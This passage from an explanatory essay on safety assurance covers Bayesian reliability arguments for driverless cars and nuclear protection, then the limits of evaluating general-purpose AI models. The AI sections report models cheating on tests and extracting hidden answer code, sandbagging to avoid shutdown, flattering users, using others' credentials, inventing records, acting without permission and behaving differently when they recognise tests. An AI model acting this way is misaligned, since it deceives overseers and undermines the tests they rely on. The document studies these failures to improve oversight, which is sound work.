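2. In the least favourable case, a vehicle that meets the goal only just meets it, and a vehicle that doesn't is only just worse than a human driver.
3. Over *n* miles without a death, the odds then grow by a factor of *e*^(*dn*), where *d* is the difference between the two rates, about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸.
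4. This factor reaches 2.11 after about 69 million miles.

The table adds two more starting beliefs to the 10 and 90 per cent in the study.

| Belief before the road tests that the vehicle meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The main objection to the method, as the last row shows, is that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior belief. An assessor who starts at 95 per cent confidence needs no road tests, and one who starts at 90 per cent gains only five percentage points from 69 million miles. Confidence of 90 per cent is also very high for a vehicle that has not yet been tested on the road.

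Zhao and colleagues reply that developers need considerable confidence anyway before they can responsibly test on public roads. This confidence could come from a simple safety system that stops the car without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They argue that other Bayesian calculations also need a prior, usually a complete distribution that contains unjustified assumptions. Their method uses only the beliefs the assessor has stated, and a disappointing result shows which evidence is missing. But they acknowledge that more work is needed on how to support strong enough beliefs for automated vehicles.

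The reply is convincing about the mathematics, but it doesn't show that anyone can justify a figure of 90 per cent. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* examines one possible basis for such a figure, the operating record of earlier, similar systems. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experiment to test whether confidence in fault-freeness leads to sound predictions.

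A failure during testing adds more to the required mileage when the prior is strong. If one person dies during the tests, the distance required by the same formula rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, whereas the conventional calculation rises only from 275 to 435 million. In the least favourable case, a good vehicle has a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, so a death during the tests would be almost impossible if the vehicle were good, and one death is strong evidence that it isn't.

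Zhao and colleagues also consider software updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it must drive about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the assessor's strong initial belief was about the old version.

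### A complex system with a simple backup

A belief in perfection is also useful when a complex system has a simple backup. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts with the example of the nuclear power station Sizewell B. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is perfect. The secondary system is much simpler and doesn't depend on software. Either can shut down the reactor, so protection fails only if both systems fail.

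According to Littlewood, the final claims were a pfd of 10⁻³ for the main system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary one. Multiplying them to get the required 10⁻⁷ is valid only if the two systems fail independently, and they may not, as Knight and Leveson's program versions did not. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are difficult, and each of two systems fails on a tenth of the difficult demands and never on the others. Each then has a pfd of 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the two pfds gives 1 in a million. But even if their failures on difficult demands are independent, both systems fail on 1 demand in 10,000.

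Littlewood and Rushby showed that one may instead multiply the main system's pfd by the probability that the backup is imperfect:

1. If protection fails on a demand, the main system has failed and the backup must be imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect backup, namely that it fails whenever the main system does.
3. Whether the backup contains a fault was settled when engineers built it, and doesn't depend on which demand arises. So if the two probabilities are known, a failure of the main system on this demand doesn't make a fault in the backup any more likely.
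4. The probability that protection fails is therefore at most the main system's pfd times the probability that the backup is imperfect.

If the main system has a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and the backup has a 99 per cent probability of perfection, protection fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. Difficult demands don't affect this result, because the calculation already assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever it is needed.

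In practice an assessor has to estimate both probabilities, and doubts about them may be linked. If the main system fails in tests, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would affect the backup too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance, *C*, for causes the two have in common, and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible, cautious value.

For the shuttle, the backup might be a small verified monitor with its own radar, which prevents the shuttle from pulling out when a vehicle is too close. If the main software has a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and the monitor has a 99 per cent probability of perfection, multiplying the pfd by the remaining 1 per cent gives 1 in a million. With *C* at 10⁻⁵, the total is 11 in a million, of which 10 come from common causes. More test merges would hardly lower this figure. The town would do better to check that the two systems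 don't share a sensor, a power supply or a mistaken requirement.

Nobody can be certain that a simple system is perfect either. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" backup, which may have faults as long as its pfd is extremely small. A backup can also cause danger by acting when it shouldn't, and a full calculation has to include such failures. Rushby cites an Airbus A300 whose electronic flight displays restarted in 1997 while the crew were trying to regain control.

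### When good evidence lowers confidence

Safety standards sometimes recommend an argument with two "legs", such as tests and a proof, so that one can make up for weaknesses in the other. In his 2007 talk, Littlewood reported a study with David Wright of how much this helps. They used a Bayesian network to model a simple protection system with a claimed pfd below 1 in 1,000. The network linked the system's true quality to the specification, the test oracle, the test results and the outcome of the proof.

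They found sets of beliefs for which favourable evidence lowers confidence. In one of them, more than 17,000 passed tests reduced confidence in the claim from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent. As in Salako and Zhao's calculation, a long run without failures makes the assessor suspect that something is wrong with the tests, in this case with the oracle. An assessor who thinks that a bad oracle and a bad system tend to occur together will then also have more doubt about the system.

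They were more surprised that adding a favourable second leg to an argument can also reduce confidence. A simplified example with invented numbers shows one way in which this can happen. Suppose 100 development projects include:

- 80 good systems, of which all pass the tests and 56 pass an attempted proof (the other proofs are too difficult to complete);
- 15 systems with coding errors, which fail both the tests and the proof;
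- 5 systems built to a specification that omits the difficult cases, which pass the tests because the oracle uses the same specification, and pass the proof because the difficult cases are missing.

Before any evidence, confidence in a system is 80 per cent. A successful proof alone raises it to 92 per cent (56 of 61), and passed tests alone raise it to 94 per cent (80 of 85). But adding a successful proof to passed tests lowers confidence from 94 to 92 per cent (56 of 61), because the tests had already ruled out the coding errors and a flawed specification makes a successful proof more likely.

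Littlewood wasn't sure how often this happens in practice. For other plausible beliefs in the model, a second leg gave a respectable increase in confidence. In the example, the remedy is an oracle that doesn't depend on the specification, such as drivers who judge recorded merges without having seen the specification.

### Removing reasons for doubt

Other researchers put the effort into finding what could be wrong with an argument instead of calculating its strength. In *eliminative argumentation*, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed, confidence in a claim grows as developers identify defeaters and remove them. For the shuttle's merging tests, the list might begin like this:

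| Defeater | Possible response |
|---|---|
| The town tested a different version of the software | Compare the installed program with the tested one |
| The oracle overlooked some dangerous merges | Run it on recordings of known failures |
| A parked lorry hides approaching cars | Ban parking near the junction and check that drivers comply |
| The list of hazards is incomplete | Document the search for hazards and ask outsiders to look for more |

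Rushby wants a safety case to be *indefeasible*, meaning that its authors have considered everything so thoroughly that no new information would change the conclusion. He illustrates this with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock showing two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief was true and she had a reason for it, but learning that the clock had stopped would have undermined it. Similarly, a vehicle may be safe even though the tests that convinced its developer were worthless.

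To meet this standard, Rushby separates two kinds of step. Some steps go from evidence to a simple claim, such as from test records to "the shuttle passed 299,572 random merges". In these steps, an assessor judges whether the evidence is strong enough to accept the claim. The evidence should be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. All other steps combine claims and must be deductive, so the conclusion can't be false if the claims are true.

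The argument "we dealt with these twelve hazards, so the shuttle is safe" is not deductive, because there may be a thirteenth. Rushby would add the claim that these are the only hazards. The doubt remains, but reviewers can now see it and ask for evidence about how the developers searched for hazards. He considers it irresponsible to leave a gap in the reasoning if anyone knows what would fill it. Because developers tend to look for evidence that confirms their own case, he also wants reviewers with different points of view to challenge every step, and the safety case to record each challenge and the response.

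Rushby later developed these ideas with Robin Bloomfield into a method called *Assurance 2.0*, in which the safety case includes the defeaters and the answers to them.

### Should confidence be a number?

Littlewood thinks safety cases need a formal calculus of confidence, and that unaided expert judgement can go badly wrong. A regulator once told him that he believed the Airbus A320's flight control system met its limit of 10⁻⁹, but Littlewood thinks a rigorous argument would give very low confidence in such a claim. He and Wright found the effect of the second leg only by calculation, and it surprised them.

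Rushby doesn't recommend assessing every step numerically in most safety cases, partly because small doubts accumulate. If an argument depends on 100 independent claims and each has a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 37 per cent. It is also impossible to calculate the probability that reviewers have missed a defeater. Removing nine of ten known defeaters doesn't make a claim 90 per cent certain, because the remaining one may be fatal and there may be others that nobody has found.

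The two approaches are closer than this suggests, since Rushby helped develop the two-channel result and uses the probability of perfection to explain why aircraft certification works. He argues that the formula needs a judgement that the system is acceptably likely to be free of faults, and that a sound argument can support this judgement without giving an exact probability. But the judgement must be strong enough for the decision, and only a calculation can show how strong it needs to be.

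The town can therefore work backwards from the reliability it wants. Suppose it wants at least a 95 per cent chance that the interlock, having passed *n* tests, will survive the next *n* demands. Solving 2√*q*/(1 + √*q*) = 0.95 gives a probability of perfection, *q*, of about 82 per cent. The reviewers only have to decide whether they would put the probability above 82 per cent once the known defeaters are answered, so they needn't agree on whether it is 85 or 95. For a sealed unit whose code nobody has seen, they probably would not put it that high.

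## Can evaluations of a general-purpose AI model support a safety claim?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers can inspect every number in a model's neural network, but they can't tell from them what the model will do. They are in much the same position as the town with its sealed interlock, and they rely mostly on tests, which they call *evaluations*.

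Evaluations can support a claim about ability, for example that the model can't help anyone attack a power grid, however hard they try to make it. They can also support a claim about behaviour, for example that the model rarely gives dangerous advice although it could.

### The inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four categories, starting with total inability to cause a catastrophe. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, turn the inability argument into a template for cyberattacks. They chose it because it is the simplest and best understood, and because developers already relied on it, often without spelling it out. The claim has to hold even with all the model's safeguards switched off. Simplified a little, the steps are:

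1. Separate attacks that resemble known ones from new kinds of attack. Developers can list the known kinds and test for them. For new kinds, they have to watch how people use the model, and be ready to revise the safety case or take the model offline.
2. Describe the known attacks as combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, and evaluate at least the easiest, meaning those that need the least sophisticated abilities. One example is a technically competent person without security expertise who looks for weaknesses in the software of critical national infrastructure.
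3. Choose *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the attack and are feasible to run. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system.
4. Set a threshold, such as the score that a cybersecurity apprentice reaches with only an internet search to help.
5. Run the model on the tasks, alone or with a person assisting, and show that it stays below the threshold.
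6. Show that the testers got as much out of the model as the attacker could.

If every step holds, a non-expert with the model is still less capable than an apprentice. Since the model doesn't help enough even with the easiest attacks, Goemans and colleagues think another area of high concern is unlikely.

The template sets no numerical limit on the risk, because the researchers who wrote it think nobody can yet evaluate such limits reliably for the most capable models. They also leave some assumptions without evidence, such as the assumption that they have identified all the main ways testers can underestimate what a model can do. They acknowledge that the template doesn't guarantee safety.

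### Does failing an easy task imply failing a hard one?

The argument assumes that a model which fails an easier task also fails every harder one. This is logically equivalent to the rationality assumption that passing a harder test implies passing every easier one. Five of the eight autopilots described earlier violated it.

There is particular reason to doubt that evaluations can support a safety claim about an AI model, because testers usually judge a task's difficulty by how hard people find it, and the order of difficulty may be different for a model. A model might fail a puzzle that most students solve, yet find a flaw in a program of 100,000 lines because it can read the whole program in minutes.

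The assumption has the best support when the easy task is a necessary part of the harmful act. An attacker has to find a weakness before exploiting it, so a model that can't find any can't carry out the attack by itself. But an attacker could buy details of a known weakness and use the model only to exploit it. Goemans and colleagues therefore use separate tasks for finding weaknesses and for exploiting them.

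If a test task is not a necessary part of causing the harm, other evidence has to show that its results predict the harmful ability. Goemans and colleagues suggest experiments in which people of known skill attempt the same tasks, estimates by experts, and checks of whether evaluators can forecast results under new conditions. They acknowledge that volunteers lack a real attacker's motivation, and that the shortage of reliable data on how much models help people makes an inability case less credible. Commercial pressure can also lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model happens to fail, and governments keep some methods of attack secret.

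Repeated attempts are a further problem. Suppose a model fails 100 independent attempts at tasks of the same difficulty. At 95 per cent confidence, its success rate is below 2.95 per cent. But at a rate just below that, an attacker who makes another 100 attempts has nearly a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The same is true for any number of failed attempts, so a developer can't exclude success by an attacker who tries as often as the testers did. A large margin helps, because a model that also fails tasks far easier than the attack requires probably has a success rate at the attack much lower than the bound.

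### Abilities that the tests don't bring out

In an inability argument, anything that makes the model fail a test makes it look safer, so a badly worded instruction or a tool that crashes can produce a false claim of safety. When a faulty camera makes the shuttle fail a test, by contrast, the result is a false alarm.

Getting a model to show its full ability is called *elicitation*. Testers try different instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, and add software that lets it work through a task in many steps. They can also fine-tune it by training it further on examples of solved tasks. Goemans and colleagues say these methods can improve performance dramatically, and they want testers to continue until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and more effort brings little improvement.

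An attacker may still get more out of the model than the testers did. A state might, for example, fine-tune it on a private collection of software weaknesses. Someone might also discover a better elicitation method a year after release, which could make the inability claim false even though the model hasn't changed. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds low enough to allow for this. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, the thresholds have to allow for many years of such discoveries, because the developer can't withdraw the copies.

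A model might also fail a test on purpose, for instance to avoid being shut down. Researchers call this *sandbagging*. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Fine-tuning is a partial check because it should bring out an ability the model is hiding, but it can fail if the training examples solve the task in a way that doesn't suit the model.

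### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its *50 per cent time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR had already concluded that small improvements on an earlier model, GPT-5, were unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through a model copying itself without permission. The new estimate was in line with the trend, so METR judged the new model a low-risk improvement. This inability argument relies partly on tests of a different model.

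In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way, to find out whether it had crossed the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety rules for a model's ability to improve AI systems itself. But the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task had ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up.

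The result depended on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work. The interval is wide because excluding runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

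Only the test oracle differs between rows; the model's behaviour is the same. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible, while counting it as success credits the model with solving problems it avoided. An inability claim needs an upper limit on ability, so a cautious assessor would take the highest figure, 270 hours, but METR considers that far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

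METR did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't crossed the threshold. Its reason was that the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared suggested the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. This is a reasonable judgement of what is most likely, but it is weaker as a safety claim, because a trend can't rule out a model that departs from it, and evaluators most need to catch such a model.

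METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But it adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### From 10,000 prompts to a billion queries

A claim about a model's behaviour is hard to support by testing because users send so many queries. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from real use, and the model answers all of them safely. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence. If users send a billion queries, there could still be about 300,000 failures within that bound. To show with the same confidence that we should expect fewer than one failure in a billion queries, the developer would need about 3 billion clean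 tests, and something would have to judge every answer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from each prompt. A language model normally picks each word at random, using probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can produce 1,000 refusals and then a harmful answer. The paper calls the chance that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Testers can estimate it by generating many answers to the same prompt. They can also calculate the probability of one particular answer directly from the word probabilities, even if it is only one in a million.

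The forecast then works as follows.

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each of, say, 1,000 prompts.
2. Take the ten highest values. They show roughly what level 1 prompt in 100 exceeds, and what level 1 prompt in 1,000 exceeds.
3. Take the logarithm of each of these probabilities and drop the minus sign. On this scale, 1 in a million is 6 and 1 in 10,000 is 4.
4. Assume that this number shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues base this assumption on extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample.
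5. Estimate the factor from the ten prompts and extend the pattern to larger numbers.

Here is an invented example in which the factor is two thirds:

| Number of prompts | Logarithm without the minus sign | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

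A tester who generated one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But the forecast is that the worst of a million prompts will produce one about once in 15 attempts.

Harm can also come from many prompts that each carry a tiny risk. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, about five will produce one. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk.

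The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on several of the company's Claude models. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and the researchers used a small set of prompts to forecast the results for a larger one. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single worst prompt, 72 per cent of forecasts across all the sample sizes they tried were that close. The average error for the worst prompt was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Most of the large misses concerned very small probabilities. The method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

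They also tried the forecasting method on behaviour nobody was trying to provoke. They gave a model different standing instructions, such as acting as a sales or health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would give it more power or keep it from being switched off. The forecasts were again better than those from the bell curve. However, answers to such questions may not show what a model does in a real task.

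Step 4 is a test hypothesis, and it can be false. Suppose one prompt in 10 million is written in an unusual format that always produces a harmful answer. A sample of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly contain none of these, so its ten highest values will not reflect them, but a billion queries will include about 100. The experiments also covered only sets up to 1,000 times as large as the sample, while going from 10,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for such large increases, but checking this would be prohibitively expensive.

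### Users who change and users who attack

The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the queries in use. For a shuttle on a fixed route, the town can check this with traffic counts, but a chatbot's uses are not fixed in this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. Prompts sampled in the previous year would have given such conversations too little weight. New abilities also attract new uses, so releasing a model can change the operational profile.

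Some users deliberately look for failures. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers send prompts from a fixed distribution, whatever the model answers, but a real attacker reads the refusal and rewrites the prompt. If the attacker can find the one prompt in 10 million that works, its rarity in ordinary use gives no protection.

Developers can test a model by imitating attackers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes "auditor agents", AI systems that change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. Such a search can find failures that sampling would miss, but it can't show how often they occur in use. If it finds none, a different search might still find some.

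### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing on real users doesn't solve the problem if the oracle is wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the launch on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began to restore the old version on Monday.

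OpenAI reports that the update's results on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch tests did not include one for flattery, and the company decided to trust the positive results. It later called this decision wrong.

The trial with users failed in a more instructive way. It used real conversations, so it matched the operational profile more closely than any set of invented prompts could. But it measured success partly by whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up, and people often like being agreed with, so the oracle tended to count the fault as a success. Testing with more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the same bias would have remained.

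The same kind of signal had probably helped to cause the fault. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI thinks the changes together may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. It has since promised to block launches based on qualitative warnings, even when the measurements look good.

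OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks also exposed failures that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

### Models that recognise tests

When the town tests its shuttle, it can assume that the shuttle doesn't behave better because it is being tested, but developers of AI models can no longer assume this about their models. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI says that models get better at spotting artificial details, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may be easy for the next to recognize as a test.

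Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of 10,000 test prompts as tests and always behaves well on those. If all 10,000 answers are clean, only 1,000 of them are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. That still assumes the unrecognised prompts are a fair sample. If the model recognises every prompt about a dangerous subject because they share a similar style, the clean answers support no bound on dangerous behaviour.

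Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what the model believes the test is for. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such tests can help a developer judge which of two models behaves better. But a safety case usually requires an estimate of how often a model will misbehave, and the rates in the tests differed from those in real use by an amount that nobody knew in advance.

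One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has a new model continue them. If the task involves tools, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and mistakes in the simulation can reveal that the situation is artificial.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, and OpenAI detected and reported this and other misbehaviour. METR therefore thinks that OpenAI would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Salako and Zhao's assessor similarly lost confidence after too many passed tests. METR says that tests before release can't show whether a model with a clean record behaves well or hides its misbehaviour, because telling the difference requires deep access to the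 developer's internal systems.

### Can such a safety case justify deployment now?

Supporters of safety cases for AI make a modest claim. Goemans and colleagues argue that developers already release models based on evaluations, so it is better to write the argument down so that others can find its weak points. They think even an imperfect safety case would make release decisions more rigorous. Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability case too, but they don't claim that one like it would be sufficient or sound, even for systems in the near future.

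OpenAI now wants developers to make such arguments during training, before they decide whether to deploy a model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of a leading model that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make these cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that nobody planned.

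The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment. The guidelines also recommend tracking how often a model recognises tests and setting limits above which the developer should stop. Covering training is consistent with practice in safety-critical industries, where, as Feakins and colleagues point out, a safety case starts with development and continues until the system is taken out of service.

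The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out. But he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that they rely on listing risks. Rushby found the same gap in the argument from twelve known hazards, and it is wider here because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. Goemans and colleagues describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge.

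Outside assessors may help with some of this. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations access to internal material, to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not reward subversion.
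- Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion don't produce any.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, its developer could detect this.

The last claim concerns the oracle. Without that claim, the two before it give little support, because undetected subversion would leave the same clean record. Separating the claims lets a reviewer see where the argument is weakest. thezvi objects that the access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

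Evaluations seem able to support some narrow safety claims. If a model fails tasks much easier than the harmful act, despite serious efforts to elicit its abilities and with no signs that it cheated or recognized the test, a developer can reasonably conclude that it can't yet perform the act. Evaluations don't support a claim that a capable model will misbehave less than once in a billion uses. As models gain ability, developers can make fewer claims of inability and have to argue instead that their safeguards would contain a model that misbehaved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safeguards of this kind, with isolated computers, monitoring and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public.

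It takes far fewer tests to justify withholding a model than releasing it. Suppose a developer will accept at most 1 serious failure in 10,000 tasks. Showing that a model meets this limit takes about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. But three failures in the first 1,000 tests are enough to reject the model, because a model that met the limit would fail three or more times in only about one of every 6,500 sets of 1,000 tests.

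In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi, reported that it had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in tests of how well it follows people's intentions. It was less honest about which actions it had taken. It also pressed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI could decide by comparing the model with its predecessor, without knowing how often this behaviour would occur in public use or whether it had found every fault. The company's own study suggests that such tests work best for comparisons. The tests might have exaggerated the problem, in which case OpenAI delayed a usable model. It hopes to train the same base model further and release later versions, which will need their own evidence.

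## How do regulators and developers decide on deployment from limited tests?

Regulators approve reactors, airliners and driverless cars even though no feasible number of tests could demonstrate the failure rates they want. British nuclear inspectors limit how much reliability can be claimed for a single computer system, and if a plant needs more, they expect a simpler backup. Aviation authorities rely on the development process and on checks of how thoroughly the tests exercised the code. The rules for automated vehicles mostly require a safety case and monitoring after release.

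### A limit on claims for nuclear software

Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use its guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) to assess such software. The guide highly recommends statistical testing, but only for systems that act on demand, such as a reactor's protection system. ONR sets the conditions described earlier for valid tests, and warns that much of the work goes into defining the operational profile and building the test equipment.

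Supporting a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000 at 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, or 32 days at one minute per simulated emergency. Confidence of 50 per cent, which takes about 7,000 tests, may be enough when engineers use the figure in a risk model of the whole plant. Such a model combines many components, and a cautious figure for each would exaggerate the total risk. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has published a statistical testing method for the same purpose, and researchers have applied it to a control system at a test reactor in Idaho.

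The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires more than passed tests. The operator must also show that the developers worked to a high standard, and people independent of the supplier must examine the finished product. If they find a significant number of faults, those faults must be corrected, and the operator must also look for similar errors elsewhere in the development process and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

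ONR sorts systems into three classes by their importance to safety. The last column shows how many tests a system would have to pass without failure to support the best claim at 99 per cent confidence.

| Class | Usual claim (pfd) | Best claim ONR expects to accept | Tests for the best claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 46,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 4,600 |
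| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | about 460 |

ONR bases its pfd limit of 1 in 10,000 on what current techniques can justify for complex systems, and leaves room for a lower figure if software engineering improves. The number of tests alone doesn't explain the limit, since a pfd of 1 in 100,000 would take about 460,000 tests, which ten machines could run in about a month at one minute each. Littlewood and Strigini's objection to a single limit for all software applies here too, but a fixed limit prevents a developer from gaining ever more credit by running more tests with the same flawed oracle.

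### Sizewell B and the UK EPR

Accounts differ on how Sizewell B's two protection systems shared their combined pfd of 1 in 10 million. ONR, like Littlewood, gives 1 in 1,000 for the computerised main system and 1 in 10,000 for the backup. The *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear safety, gives 1 in 10,000 for the main system alone. In both accounts, the combined figure depended on a backup built from simple hardware.

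The UK EPR, a later reactor design by EDF and AREVA, at first had no such backup. It relied on two computer platforms, for which the companies claimed pfds of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Together these multiply to 1 in a billion, a hundred times better than Sizewell B. In 2009 HSE judged that the two claims would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". The first claim was beyond the normal limit and the second was at it. The same company had originally developed both platforms, and as far as HSE knew, one had not been developed to the standards for nuclear protection systems. Less critical systems also seemed able to send commands to more critical ones, so a fault could spread.

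EDF and AREVA recalculated the risk of the whole plant after claiming lower reliability for the computers. The estimate came close to the regulator's basic safety levels or exceeded them, so the companies couldn't solve the problem by correcting the figures. HSE suggested a hardware backup and pointed out that Olkiluoto 3, a reactor in Finland, had one, which indicated that a backup was reasonably practicable.

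The companies reduced their claims, added a protection system without computers and allowed the main protection system to send information to less critical systems but not to receive it over the network. In ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the inspector concluded that the control systems were adequate for construction in Britain, subject to further information as the detailed design progressed. The companies had also planned statistical tests, but these could not have justified the original claim. Even if each platform had met its own target, the claim would still have required evidence that the two fail independently. ONR still regards independence as an open question for pairs of complex computer systems. It normally expects one of the two to be simple hardware, though it may accept a complex pair after a special case-by-case assessment.

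### Aviation software and the limit of 10⁻⁹

The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour applies to a dangerous event, such as the loss of all flight controls, and engineers check it using only hardware failure rates. For software, the severity of the event determines a level, which determines how much evidence DO-178C requires.

Part of this evidence is structural coverage. Testers derive tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests run. Code that no test reaches may be unnecessary, or a test or requirement may be missing. At the third-highest level, the tests must run every statement. At the second-highest, they must also make each decision come out both true and false. The highest level adds *modified condition/decision coverage*, for which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

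Suppose an aircraft may deploy its ground spoilers, the panels that help it slow down after landing, only when both main wheels carry weight. Three tests are enough for the highest level of coverage:

| Left wheel carries weight | Right wheel carries weight | Spoilers |
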